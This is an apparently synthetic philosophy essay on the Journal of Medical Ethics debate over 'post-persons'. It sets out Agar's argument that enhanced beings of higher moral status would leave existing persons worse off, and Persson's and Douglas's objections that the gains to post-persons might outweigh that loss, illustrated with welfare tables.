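# When a loss to existing persons is bad overall: weighing it against gains to beings of higher moral status

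## Persons, post-persons and the disagreement about them

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, genetic changes or electronics to raise the capacities of people who are already healthy. Some philosophers ask whether enhancement could go so far that the resulting beings would count for more, morally, than human adults do. They call these hypothetical beings post-persons. Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argued that post-persons are possible and that people who stayed as they are would probably lose by their arrival. He concluded that creating post-persons would be "a morally bad thing", and that since nobody has an obligation to create them, nobody should. Ingmar Persson, in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013), and Thomas Douglas, in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), deny that this conclusion follows from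 the loss, because post-persons would have lives and gains of their own, which might matter more than what everyone else lost.

The exchange took place in the Journal of Medical Ethics. Agar's article went online on August 24, 2012, Douglas's commentary on October 9, and Agar's reply to the commentators, *Still afraid of needy post-persons* (2012), on November 17. The printed issue (volume 39, number 2), which also included Persson's commentary, followed in 2013, so later authors cite Agar's article as a work of that year. Russell Powell's editorial for the issue, *The biomedical enhancement of moral status*, credited Allen Buchanan with first treating the subject systematically. Buchanan did so in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), where he doubted that anything could rank above a person.

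### Moral standing and moral status

Agar takes two terms from Buchanan. A being has moral standing if it "counts morally, in its own right". Moral status is comparative, so of two beings that both have standing, one may count for more than the other. However, the 2017 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* treats the two terms as usually meaning the same. A dog counts in its own right because people have a reason to spare it pain for its own sake, whatever follows for anyone else. Any reason to save a wedding ring from a fire comes entirely from the ring's owner, so the ring has no moral standing.

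Most people roughly rank things by moral status without much thought. In Agar's example of a burning building, it would be a moral mistake to rescue a rock instead of a cat, or a cat instead of a person. He puts rocks at the bottom, with a status of zero, then animals that can feel, such as sheep, cats and toads, and then persons.

On the accounts relevant here, persons have a higher moral status than cats because of a mental capacity. Followers of Kant say this capacity is practical reason, the ability to act on reasons, to answer to others for what one does and to demand the same of them. Followers of Locke say it is a rational being's awareness of itself as having interests that persist over time. Agar thinks his argument works on either account. Jeff McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), shows how badly any such account fits the common belief that humans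 with the most severe cognitive limitations have the same moral protection as everyone else. Agar, Persson and Douglas do not address that problem.

Moral status is different from moral character. Agar calls a treatment that improves people's conduct by making them kinder or less prejudiced an enhancement of moral disposition. An enhancement of moral status would change what others owe the enhanced being, giving it a stronger claim to certain benefits and more protection from certain harms. If engineers used implants to give a sheep the mental powers of a human adult, people would owe the sheep whatever they owe a person. According to Powell, virtually everyone in the debate accepts that a change of this sort would raise a being's moral status.

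The disagreement is about post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons. Post-persons would still have the capacities of persons, so Agar uses "mere persons" for beings who are persons but not post-persons, though "persons" alone is usually clear enough. If post-persons existed, a rescuer who could save only one individual would have to save a post-person rather than a person, other things being equal. McMahan, who calls such beings supra-persons, suggests that saving fewer of them than of ordinary humans might be enough to justify killing one innocent person.

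Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, gives a less violent example. Human adults usually think they are entitled to run political institutions that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand and that children may not join. Beings capable of much more sophisticated coordination might have the same right to introduce arrangements that ordinary humans could not understand. Ordinary humans would then be unable to participate effectively in politics, and they would have no grounds to complain that anyone had wronged them.

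### Whether anything could rank above persons

Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. It depends on having the capacity for practical reason, and how well someone reasons beyond that point makes no difference to her moral status. The view is plausible because people differ widely in how well they reason, yet hardly anyone believes that better reasoners matter more. On this view, making a person cleverer would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" (Buchanan, quoted by Agar). Buchanan also observes that nobody has said what a higher threshold would consist in. He accepts that failing to imagine one doesn't prove the idea incoherent, but he finds the claim that there is one unconvincing until somebody describes it.

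Agar accepts that all human persons are equals and asks what sort of threshold their equality requires. He borrows Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacities raises status, whereas above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but larger ones might. A Spanish language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two intermediate students may differ a good deal in ability, and a big enough improvement would move either of them up. If "moderate" covers the full range of ability found among human persons, a weak threshold explains their equality as well as a strong one does. Agar concludes only that human equality is compatible with both kinds of threshold, and so doesn't settle whether a much larger improvement would raise status.

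Agar also explains why the description is missing. If the criterion for a status is a cognitive capacity, beings who lack that capacity will typically be unable to grasp the criterion. Someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the key steps of the proof, perhaps slowly. Similarly, someone who understood the reasoning peculiar to post-persons could do some of it, and would therefore be a post-person, though not a very able one. We should thus expect humans to be clueless about higher statuses if such statuses exist, but Agar admits that we should expect the same if they don't.

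Agar therefore needs positive evidence, and he offers an inductive argument. He argues that practical reason, like mathematics and unlike knowledge of English, has no upper limit, which leaves a vast range of possible minds above the human one. The comparatively small range that humans know directly contains three moral statuses, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons, so he thinks it would be surprising if the range above contained no fourth. He expects that enhanced beings would identify a further threshold of moral status, and he holds that ordinary people should defer to them on such matters if they are sincere, much as a middling mathematics student defers to a far better one. He calls the argument moderately strong and rates it above the case for intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, because his argument starts from three known statuses rather than one inhabited planet.

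Mihailov and Dragomir (2018), in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, reply that Agar has less evidence than it seems and that it is of the wrong sort. Rocks have no interests, so their "zero status" is simply the absence of status, and without it Agar has only two observations. They add that induction normally uses cases of a thing to infer further cases of the same thing, whereas Agar uses known kinds of status to infer a kind that nobody has met. They allow that one can sometimes extrapolate to a new kind when the known kinds form a series, but they argue that these do not. On Agar's own account, animals have their status because they can feel pleasure and pain, and persons have theirs because they can reason, so the two kinds of status do not lie on a single scale that could extend to a third.

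There is also no theory to make up for the shortage of cases. People who infer that there is life on other planets can use physics and biology to work out the conditions under which life arises, but nobody has a comparable account of how gains in cognition lead to gains in moral status. The objection seems right about how likely post-persons are, but it does not show that they are impossible, and Mihailov and Dragomir do not say that it does.

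McMahan had already responded more directly, by offering an example of what Buchanan said was missing. He suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same capacities would not be enough for a higher status. But human self-consciousness seems to have emerged from the combined growth of capacities that animals have, and further growth might produce something equally new. He imagines a being that could experience another individual's mental states while reflecting on them from its own point of view. This ability would serve moral agency better than human empathy does, and many philosophers already tie the higher form of status to moral agency. McMahan concedes that such speculations prove nothing, but he finds it a little too convenient that the highest possible threshold should be the one humans have just cleared.

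In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, Terrill (2021) goes further than McMahan and holds that philosophers who ground moral status in respect for persons must, on their own principles, accept that radically enhanced beings would have a higher moral status.

We can ask how to weigh losses against gains without settling this disagreement, because we need only suppose that post-persons are possible. Persson grants this outright, and Douglas is sympathetic to it. If Buchanan were right, enhancement might still bring gains to some people and losses to others, but all of them would count equally, so the special difficulty about status would not arise.

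### Welfare, harm and reasons

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or goods such as friendship and knowledge, but the dispute between Agar and his critics does not depend on the answer. In this dispute, something harms a person if it reduces her welfare.

That definition is loose in two places. First, it doesn't distinguish between being worse off in some respect and being worse off overall. A vaccination hurts, which leaves a child worse off in one respect, but the child is better off overall for having had it. Douglas uses "net harm" for cases where an individual's losses and benefits, taken together, leave her worse off. He needs the distinction because the loss that Agar chiefly fears for persons is a greater liability to permissible harm, meaning that others could more often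 harm or sacrifice them without wronging them. Someone might suffer that loss and never be in a situation where it mattered, or might gain enough in other ways to make up for it.

Persson and Douglas also use different baselines. Persson writes of persons who are worse off than they were before post-persons arrived, and Douglas of persons who are worse off than they would have been if post-persons had never existed. The two baselines usually give the same result, but not always. If a severe drought were coming and post-persons, once they existed, managed to soften it, persons might be worse off than before but better off than they would have been without post-persons. Douglas's comparison is more useful for deciding whether to create post-persons, since it compares the available options.

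Showing that an act would harm someone does not show that there is any reason to avoid it. Douglas describes a student, Jane, who cannot afford the latest textbook but can get cognition-enhancing drugs that her classmates are not using. Taking them would harm her classmates by making them less effective competitors than they would otherwise have been. But their lead over her was plausibly unfair, so it is not obvious that she has any reason to refrain for their sake.

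Even when a harm gives a reason against something, that reason may be outweighed. Buchanan noticed that Francis Fukuyama, Leon Kass and Michael Sandel, all critics of biological enhancement, gave reasons against it without weighing them against the reasons in favour. He inferred that they must think their reasons are conclusive, and Douglas explains what that would involve. A reason against doing something counts against it, however weakly. A decisive reason outweighs, on its own, all the reasons on the other side. A conclusive reason is so obviously decisive that anyone can see this without weighing it against the others. Having a reason against something is therefore much weaker than having a conclusive one. Written language and schools brought harms as well as benefits, so there was presumably some reason against them, yet many people would say that earlier generations had decisive reasons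 to introduce both.

If Agar is right to predict that persons would lose, there is a reason against creating post-persons. He thinks this loss settles the matter, which it does only if the reason is decisive.

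## Agar's argument that existing persons would lose

Agar bases his prediction that persons would lose largely on what morality seems to allow humans to do to animals. He doesn't claim to be certain that post-persons are possible or that their arrival would go badly for everyone else, but he thinks both are likely enough that the risk isn't worth taking. He makes this case in the second part of his article and returned to it in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013). Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons*, describes two of the book's chapters as more elaborate versions of the article.

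As a list of premises, with the conclusion last, the argument runs as follows:

1. Radical cognitive enhancement may well produce post-persons.
2. Post-persons would never treat persons wrongly, so any sacrifice they imposed on a person would be permissible.
3. In situations involving only persons, it is sometimes permissible to sacrifice a few of them to prevent a very great harm, but not to secure a very great benefit.
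4. Persons have this protection because nobody else involved has a higher moral status.
5. Post-persons would have a higher moral status, so it would be permissible to sacrifice persons to secure significant benefits for them.
6. Post-persons would have many opportunities to benefit in this way and would take them.
7. Persons would probably not receive enough in return to make up for the harm.
8. Persons would therefore probably be worse off because post-persons existed.

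Agar adds two premises to conclude that creating post-persons is wrong. He says that the loss would be so bad that even a moderate chance of it is too much, and that nobody is obliged to create post-persons.

### A transition without wrongdoing

Agar expects existing persons to suffer even in an orderly transition to a "mixed society", in which persons and post-persons live together and nobody significantly violates persons' entitlements. He thinks persons would suffer because they would be entitled to less. He sets aside Fukuyama's worry that posthumans might enslave the rest of us, as well as the fear, common in science fiction, that superior beings would victimise humans.

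He compares this to a world short of food and land after climate change. People might fight over what was left, or they might divide it according to all the relevant moral criteria. Someone who starved under a fair division would have no complaint against the people who carried it out, only against those whose earlier choices had led to the shortage. Similarly, a person whom post-persons sacrificed could complain about the decision to create them, but not about their decision to sacrifice her.

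Under this assumption, Agar's concern is what post-persons would have a right to do even if they were kind and conscientious. The developers of enhancements could try to prevent cruelty by making post-persons kind, but such safeguards wouldn't answer him.

### Supreme emergencies and supreme opportunities

Agar takes the term "supreme emergency" from McMahan's discussion. In such an emergency, it is permissible to sacrifice some individuals to save a far greater number with the same moral status. For example, he thinks it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop the reactor from destroying a nearby town. McMahan suspects that persons would be better candidates for such sacrifices than post-persons. Agar doesn't see this as a big loss if emergencies remain rare. He even allows that persons might feel adequately compensated by the higher productivity and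 scientific progress that enhancement would bring.

Agar is more worried about supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing someone would secure a great benefit. These come up much more often than emergencies, and humans routinely take them at the expense of animals. People eat animals because they taste good and are nutritious, and researchers perform painful and lethal experiments on them to learn about human diseases. We allow this suffering but insist on keeping it to a minimum. The rules for experiments on humans are far stricter, and they seem right even when relaxing them would bring great benefits.

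The line between emergencies and opportunities is blurry, though. Medical research is Agar's main example of an opportunity, but people mostly want cures because diseases cause suffering and death. An experiment that killed five people and led to a cure for Parkinson's disease might prevent as much harm as sacrificing the reactor workers would. If the experiment is still wrong, the reason can't simply be that it aims at a benefit. Perhaps it matters that the threat from the reactor is imminent, or that its workers accepted some danger when they took the job. Agar can accept that the line is blurry, since his argument requires only that persons would lose protection they now have in some large class of cases. But the loss is hard to estimate without knowing which cases belong to that class.

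### Why persons have protection now

Agar considers two explanations of why it is wrong to sacrifice persons for the sake of benefits. It may be wrong because persons have a capacity for practical reason, regardless of what anyone else is like, or because of how they rank relative to everyone else involved.

Persons would lose protection only if they have it because nobody outranks them. In that case, the mere existence of post-persons would take it away, since a being's rank can change without any change in the being itself. The tallest person in a room, for example, stops being the tallest when someone taller walks in. A protection based on practical reason would remain, because creating post-persons wouldn't make anyone else worse at reasoning.

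Agar supports the explanation by rank with two examples. People think it acceptable to feed carrots to rabbits, and to experiment on rhesus monkeys to find better treatments for serious human diseases. In both cases it seems permissible to sacrifice something of lower status to benefit a being of higher status, and Agar infers that it would probably also be permissible to sacrifice persons to benefit post-persons. He grants that Kantians speak of the incomparable value of persons, which favours the explanation by practical reason. But he thinks they could keep all of Kant's conclusions about situations in which nobody outranks persons, and revise his view only where post-persons are involved.

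I don't think the examples support this inference, because both explanations fit them equally well.

Carrots and monkeys rank below the beings that benefit from them, but they also lack practical reason, and either fact could explain why people accept sacrificing them. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a being that had practical reason but was outranked, and nobody has ever met one. Some animal cases count against the explanation by rank. Veterinary researchers kill some cats to develop treatments for other cats, and many people who accept research on monkeys accept this too. No cat outranks another, so if not being outranked were enough for protection, the cats should have it. Agar could reply that protection requires both practical reason and the highest rank. Persons would still lose out on this view, but practical reason alone explains the same cases more simply.

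Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, argues that practical reason might not keep persons safe either, because what counts as practical reasoning depends on what we take to be normal abilities. Children can reason to some extent, but adults don't treat them as full persons. Post-persons who lived for 100,000 years might think of us as gadflies, unable to hold a thought long enough to reason effectively, and they might be justified in doubting that we belong to the community of reasoning beings. If so, whether a being has practical reason would also depend partly on how it compares with others. However, the example of children supports only a weaker conclusion. Adults stop children from voting and signing contracts, but they don't conclude that they may kill a child in an experiment.

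### What a higher status would permit

According to Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, two other commentators on Agar's article, Michael Hauskeller and arguably David Wasserman, thought post-persons unlikely but not undesirable. One reason to doubt that post-persons would be dangerous is that talk of moral status may just be shorthand for differences in capacities. It isn't wrong to smash a rock, because rocks can't feel or think, and this explanation is complete without ranking rocks below cats. If all talk of status works like this, the claim that post-persons outrank us is not by itself a reason to sacrifice anyone. We would need to know which capacity they had and why it made killing a person for their benefit acceptable, since that person would lose just as much as she would now.

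Agar can answer that persons should defer to post-persons on this question, as on others about moral status. But he needs post-persons to conclude in good faith that they may sacrifice persons. Because post-persons stand to gain from ranking themselves above persons, they are not ideal judges of that ranking, however clever they are.

Agar also reports Douglas's suggestion that if the difference in status were real but small, morality might distinguish persons from post-persons only in supreme emergencies. Agar replies that the differences in status we already know of, between rocks and animals and between animals and persons, greatly affect how we may treat them. He also returns to the example of the language school, where the best beginner may know almost as much Spanish as the weakest intermediate student, yet the two classes are taught quite differently. Since each status covers a wide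 range of abilities, he expects the appropriate treatment for each to differ widely too.

The language school example shows that a small difference in ability can go with a large difference in treatment, but not that it usually does. A school has practical reasons to make its classes differ, whereas nobody designed moral statuses for such a purpose. The known gaps between moral statuses are better evidence, but there are only two, and each separates beings that have a basic capacity from things that lack it. Post-persons might differ from persons in this way, or they might just be much better at something persons can already do.

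### From liability to actual harm

Suppose persons did become more liable to permissible harm. Douglas counts this as a harm too, a "meta-harm", but it is not obvious that the added liability in itself makes anyone's life go worse. Imagine a law that lets the police detain members of some group without trial. Members who are never detained still seem to have lost something, such as their security or their equal standing with other citizens. But if welfare consists only in pleasure, a member who never hears of the law and never suffers from it is no worse off.

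Agar can avoid this dispute because he concludes that persons would be more likely to suffer significant harms, not just that others would be permitted to inflict them. He therefore has to predict what post-persons would do. Crutchfield makes the same point in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*. If sacrificing persons were merely permissible, it wouldn't follow that we should avoid creating post-persons, since we would also have to expect post-persons to make such sacrifices.

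Agar gives several reasons to expect that existing persons would lose. Researchers use monkeys because their relatedness to humans makes them good models of human disease. If post-persons developed from humans and had diseases of their own, humans might be ideal subjects for their experiments. Post-persons might also find uses for persons that we can't foresee, just as humans use many things that apes have no use for. Agar mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will spread through the universe and turn all matter and energy into material for thought, which could include human brains and bodies. These possibilities are speculative, and greater intelligence might equally help post-persons find substitutes, such as accurate simulations of disease that would reduce their need for experimental subjects.

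Rakić expects post-persons to be much more restrained, provided that they are morally as well as cognitively enhanced. Morally enhanced post-persons, in his sense, would reliably do what they believed to be right, which humans often fail to do. Humans are already more reluctant to wipe out chimpanzees or dogs than cockroaches, and more willing to approve of experiments on rats for health reasons than of killing animals for fur or ivory. Rakić infers that morally enhanced post-persons would be even more reluctant to wipe out persons. They would also owe their existence to persons who had chosen to create them, and would probably see this as another reason to respect persons' rights.

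This is some reason to think that post-persons wouldn't exterminate us, but Agar's argument doesn't require that they would, and it already assumes that they would act rightly. Like Agar, Rakić doesn't rule out sacrifices in supreme emergencies or supreme opportunities, so the two disagree less about the loss than their opposite conclusions suggest.

Rakić also argues that if morally enhanced post-persons decided to annihilate persons, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to persons' wish to survive, because post-persons make better moral judgements. But being a better judge in general doesn't guarantee being right every time. Even if the decision were right, persons would still lose everything by it, and Agar could still object to the earlier decision that made it right.

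Crutchfield is more optimistic. He argues that moral post-persons would be at least as good as the best humans, and that the best humans are admirable because they put other people's interests before their own. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, is Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector who risked his life in 1943 to bring food and medicine to Jews hiding in the sewers of Lvov. Beings like Socha would decline opportunities to benefit themselves at our expense. Crutchfield considers the objection that post-persons might feel this concern only for their equals. He replies that concern seems to widen as moral status rises, since humans care about more kinds of beings than chimpanzees do.

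Even if he is right, unselfishness would not rule out the sacrifices Agar has in mind. A researcher who experiments on monkeys is usually trying to help patients, not herself. An unselfish post-person might likewise have to choose between a sick post-person and a healthy person, and her unselfishness wouldn't settle which of them to help. If post-persons did have stronger claims, the most conscientious doctor might choose to experiment on the healthy person.

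Sparrow thinks that Agar understates the danger. For him the important question is how likely post-persons would be to sacrifice our interests, justified or not. Humans abuse animals on a huge scale even though animals' suffering matters morally, and they exploit some primates that have as good a claim to be persons as many human beings do. Sparrow even suggests that a society may mark out who has higher status partly by mistreating those of lower status. If post-persons behaved as humans have, having rights against them would do us little good.

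Sparrow's evidence makes a loss to persons more likely, but the loss would come from wrongdoing, which Agar's argument leaves out. So we can doubt that sacrificing persons would be permissible and still think that creating post-persons would endanger persons.

### Whether persons would receive enough in return

Agar thinks post-persons would be unlikely to make up for these harms, again because of how humans treat animals. Rhesus monkeys may help researchers find an expensive treatment for Parkinson's disease, but we would consider giving it to monkeys only after treating every human patient adequately. If a doctor put a monkey ahead of a human on the waiting list, we would object that the human has a higher moral status. Similarly, using new building techniques to make stimulating enclosures for sheep would seem a serious misuse of resources while humans still needed better housing.

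Agar concludes that a lower status protects a being from harm better than it secures benefits for it. He expects post-persons to benefit persons only after meeting all of their own needs. Persons would then have to hope that technology produced enough for everybody.

Douglas objects that monkeys probably are worse off because humans exist, but humans frequently mistreat animals, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat persons. The right comparison is with a world in which humans treated animals only in morally justified ways. It is not clear that animals in that world would be worse off than if humans had never existed. That depends on how much morality requires humans to compensate animals for harming them, which Agar doesn't discuss. If morality requires full compensation, post-persons who always acted rightly would provide it.

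The objection is strong against any inference from how animals actually fare. It is weaker against the example of the waiting list, where Agar appeals to a judgement about what is right. Most people think that a doctor should treat the human first, not merely that she would. But this judgement is about who should get a scarce treatment, not about whether researchers owe the monkeys something else, such as good care for the rest of their lives. Many of the monkeys die in the experiments and could not receive any later benefit, and the same would be true of a person killed in an experiment. Full compensation would be possible only for persons who survived, or for persons as a group.

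Another difficulty for Agar is that the experiments on monkeys may not be permissible. As Crutchfield points out, the argument requires that humans may sacrifice animals for their own benefit. These examples give someone who thinks this is wrong no reason to expect that it would be permissible to sacrifice persons for post-persons.

Persons also differ from monkeys in that they can make use of new knowledge. A monkey gains nothing from a published cure unless a human decides to treat it, whereas human doctors could read the research and treat their own patients. In his 2015 article, Douglas describes Buchanan's expectation that enhancement would benefit unenhanced people by lowering prices, speeding up science and helping to deal with pandemics and climate change. Some of these benefits would reach persons even if post-persons always put themselves first, because post-persons can use an idea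 without preventing persons from using it too. The benefits might not make up for a high risk of being sacrificed, but they make the treatment of monkeys a poor guide to how much persons would gain.

### How much risk is too much

Agar's premises are uncertain, but he thinks this doesn't matter much, and he returns to climate change to explain why. There was good reason to cut emissions even without climate models showing that disaster was certain, because the possible consequences were bad enough. The activities that produced the emissions also provided jobs and profits, but these didn't make up for the harm. Agar thinks creating post-persons would likewise bring real benefits to some and much greater harm to others.

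Agar is right that we can have good reason to avoid a bad outcome that is only moderately likely. But whether we should avoid it also depends on what would happen instead. Douglas discusses a strong version of the precautionary principle, on which we should never pursue a policy that carries a serious risk, whatever its expected benefits. This principle fails when every option carries a serious risk, because it rules them all out. Agar doesn't appeal to the principle by name, but he faces the same problem, since without enhancement humans might fail to solve problems such as climate change in time. Crutchfield thinks that moral post-persons would be better placed than we are to prevent such disasters, and that we should create them for our own sake.

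To show that persons would probably lose, Agar has to show that the new dangers from post-persons would probably be greater than the dangers they removed plus whatever else persons gained. His comparison with climate change doesn't show this, because we can use models to estimate the harm from emissions, but for post-persons we have only the analogy with animals. The comparison also assumes that the benefits to post-persons would matter less than the losses to persons, which his critics dispute.

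If Agar can meet these objections, he will have shown that persons would probably suffer a loss without adequate compensation. Persson is willing to suppose that this is true, but argues that Agar is biased in favour of persons when he treats their loss as enough to make creating post-persons bad.

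## From bad for persons to bad overall

Persson accepts that creating post-persons is bad for persons if persons are worse off once post-persons exist. But it may not be bad overall, because post-persons may gain enough to morally outweigh what persons lose. Persson says that Agar does not rule this out and simply assumes that whatever is bad for persons is bad overall. Persson leaves animals out to keep the comparison simple, though a complete judgement would have to include them.

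Agar mentions the benefits to enhanced beings but says that they do not, "in moral terms, make up for the costs imposed on others". He needs this claim, and the charge against him is that he gives no argument for it. He assumes it when he makes his comparison with climate change.

### Compensated and outweighed losses

Douglas distinguishes two ways benefits can make up for a loss. They compensate for it if they go to the individual who suffers the loss and leave her no worse off overall. Benefits to others can't compensate her, but they may still outweigh her loss by giving us a reason stronger than our reason to avoid the loss.

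Suppose a city builds a railway next to a woman's house, and the noise makes her life worse. If the city pays her enough, or if the trains save her an hour a day, she may be no worse off overall. If she gets neither, but thousands of other people get to work sooner, their benefits may outweigh her loss and justify the railway. She is still worse off, because benefits to other people don't compensate her.

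Most of Agar's evidence, such as his example of the monkeys and the Parkinson's treatment, is about compensation. Even if he is right that the monkeys would get little back, the benefit to the patients could still outweigh what the monkeys suffer. Agar presumably thinks it does, since he holds that such experiments are permissible.

Douglas gives an example in which nobody compensates the losers. The world contains all the animals that can feel but no persons, and a God-like observer has to decide whether to create persons. If she does, all the animals' lives will get worse, partly because persons will be allowed to sacrifice them, but many of the persons will have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it is far from clear that the observer would be wrong to create them. She has some reason to bring such lives about, and that reason may be stronger than her reasons not to harm the animals.

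Not everyone will share this judgement. A reader who thinks of factory farms may decide that the observer should leave the animals alone. But if her reason is that the animals would suffer too much, she has weighed their losses against the gains of persons, as Douglas says she should. She could avoid this weighing by holding that persons always violate animals' rights by sacrificing them. Agar can't hold this view, because he thinks humans may sacrifice animals for important benefits.

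Douglas asks whether creating post-persons would be wrong, whereas Persson asks whether the outcome would be bad. These are different questions. Many people think it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, even if the outcome would be better. Conversely, someone who buys a piano instead of giving the money to charity may make the outcome worse without doing anything wrong. So even if Persson is right, creating post-persons might be wrong for some reason other than its consequences.

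However, Agar says his argument "appeals to consequences". If the consequences aren't bad overall, he needs another reason to think that creating post-persons is wrong. He might say that persons have a right not to have their relative status lowered without their consent. The chapter on this in his later book is still called "Why Moral Status Enhancement Is a Morally Bad Thing", but it includes a section on what complaint persons could make about being harmed. A complaint doesn't have to be about the outcome as a whole, so an argument from complaints could avoid Persson's objection. Agar would then have to show that the complaint is strong enough to settle what the creators should do.

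### The same loss in two outcomes

We can make Persson's objection more precise with invented numbers. Suppose we can measure welfare on a single scale, that a unit of welfare matters equally whoever has it, and that the welfare of newly created beings counts. The last two assumptions are controversial, and later sections discuss them. In outcome A, there are 100 persons and no post-persons. In B1 and B2, there are also 10 post-persons, who are much better off in B2 than in B1.

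| Outcome | Welfare of each of 100 persons | Welfare of each of 10 post-persons | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | – | 6,000 | 60 |
| B1 | 50 | 80 | 5,800 | 52.7 |
| B2 | 50 | 120 | 6,200 | 56.4 |

Persons lose the same amount in B1 as in B2, 10 units each and 1,000 in all. But compared with A, the total falls by 200 in B1 and rises by 200 in B2. If we knew only how persons fared, we couldn't tell whether the total had gone up or down. The total would equal A's if each post-person had 100 units.

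Persson's objection doesn't depend on adding up welfare. If we used average welfare instead, both B1 and B2 would be worse than A. But the average would exceed A's if each post-person had more than 160 units. With 170 units each, it would be about 60.9. On either measure, we need to know how much post-persons gain.

Agar's own premises might seem to commit him to saying that the gains are large enough to outweigh the losses to persons. He thinks post-persons would be justified in sacrificing persons for important benefits. If each sacrifice does more good than harm, it is hard to see how the result could be bad overall.

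The sacrifices might be meeting needs that would not have existed without post-persons. Suppose post-persons suffer from a disease of their own. Before they do anything about it, each of them has 20 units, and they use resources that persons would otherwise have had, which leaves each person with 55. The total is 5,700. They then experiment on some persons and find a cure, which raises their own welfare to 80 each and lowers the average for persons to 50. The experiments raise the total by 100 to 5,800, as in B1, but it is still 200 lower than if post-persons had never existed.

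This is a good way to understand why Agar calls post-persons "morally needy", because it shows that he can consistently approve of the sacrifices and regret the decision that made them necessary. But if each post-person had 60 units before the cure and 120 after it, the total would rise from 6,100 to 6,200, higher than in A at both stages. We can't tell from post-persons' neediness how well off they would be once their needs were met.

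Douglas suggests that the case for creating post-persons might be stronger if they were enhanced persons rather than wholly new beings. If someone remained the same individual after becoming a post-person, the change could benefit her, for example by making her less liable to be sacrificed. We plausibly have reason to benefit people who already exist, so her gain would be harder to ignore.

Her gain would also be smaller, though. Suppose there are 110 persons with 60 units each, a total of 6,600. Ten of them become post-persons with 120 units, and the other 100 drop to 50. The result looks just like B2, but here the total has fallen by 400, to 6,200. Each post-person has gained only 60 units, because she would have had 60 anyway. Each would need more than 160 units for the total to rise.

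### Principles that would complete Agar's argument

If Agar doesn't want to estimate how much post-persons would gain, he needs a principle on which the loss to persons is enough to make the outcome bad.

The simplest candidate principle is that any uncompensated loss makes an outcome worse. This is plausible if "worse" means "worse in one respect". Other things being equal, it would have been better if the woman by the railway had not had to put up with the noise. But Agar needs "worse overall", and on that reading the principle contradicts itself. Suppose we can give Ann 60 units and Ben 50, or Ann 50 and Ben 60. Each option leaves one of them with an uncompensated loss compared with the other option, so the principle implies that each is worse overall than the other, which is impossible.

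Another candidate is that only persons count. But post-persons are persons too, so Agar would have to say that only mere persons count. Nobody who believed that post-persons had a higher status could accept this, because it leaves out the beings whose interests, on Agar's own view, have the strongest claim on us. A more plausible view is that only the welfare of those who will exist whatever we decide counts, which would exclude post-persons because of when and how they come to exist. The next section discusses this view, which is about creating people in general.

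Agar might instead hold that losses always outrank gains. Most people think it is worse to lose something than to miss out on something equally good. But if losses always outranked gains, a mild headache for one person would make an outcome worse even if it allowed us to cure a million others of blindness. We could instead give losses extra weight. If each unit persons lose counts double, their loss in B1 and B2 counts as 2,000, which is more than post-persons gain in either outcome. But the gains would outweigh this loss if each post-person had more than 200 units. Unless the extra weight is infinite, we still have to find out how large the gains are.

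In his 2015 article, Douglas makes a similar point about a weak version of the precautionary principle, which gives more weight to a policy's risks than to its benefits. He notes that the benefits might be so much greater that they outweigh the risks anyway. He also questions the distinction between a risk and a lost benefit. If we decide against enhancement and miss out on better medicine, we could call this a lost benefit or a risk of that decision. Similarly, persons lose and post-persons gain if we start from A, but if post-persons already existed and someone proposed returning the world to A, post-persons would stand to lose.

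Douglas considers the view that at least some harms of enhancement would be injustices, whereas failing to provide benefits such as higher productivity would wrong nobody. Since justice is plausibly more important than other moral considerations, avoiding those harms might take priority over providing the benefits. He replies that enhancement could also serve justice. A racist government might have denied some children an education, with effects so severe that adult classes alone couldn't do much to repair them. A later government could help correct this injustice by offering classes together with a drug that improved learning.

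Another reason Agar would find it hard to appeal to justice is that he assumes post-persons would act rightly, so the harms he predicts would not be injustices on their part. The people who created post-persons might have acted unjustly, but to show this Agar would need a reason beyond the harms themselves.

A further possibility is that harm to humans gives them a reason to prevent enhanced people from existing only if the harm would be impermissible. Persson claimed this in *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, part of an earlier dispute about Agar's book *Humanity's End*. He thought that morally enhanced people would be unlikely to harm anyone impermissibly. Requiring impermissibility seems too strong, because people can have a reason to prevent a harm even if nobody would wrong them by causing it, as Agar's example of the fairly divided food suggests.

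Agar (2013), in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*, replied that large benefits for the enhanced "won't morally compensate for the victimisation of the unenhanced worst off". This is again an assertion about the balance of gains and losses, but the reference to the worst off suggests a reason for it. Many philosophers think that helping people matters more the worse off they are. In B1 and B2, persons are worse off than post-persons, so their losses might matter more than post-persons' gains.

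If the worst off have absolute priority, then both B1 and B2 are worse than A, because the welfare of the worst-off group falls from 60 to 50. This priority also implies that they would still be worse if each post-person had a million units, or if each person had lost only one unit, which few people would accept.

Absolute priority for the worse off might not favour persons anyway. Many animals are presumably worse off than any typical person, so if we include them, we would have to consider first how they fared. If post-persons treated animals better than humans do, the outcome might be better overall even though persons had lost. A more moderate priority would make the loss to persons harder to outweigh, and of these principles it probably helps Agar's argument most, but large enough gains could still outweigh the loss.

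### When some gain and others lose

Almost everyone accepts the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If a new road saves some people time and makes nobody worse off, the outcome with the road is better. The principle is so widely accepted because applying it doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss.

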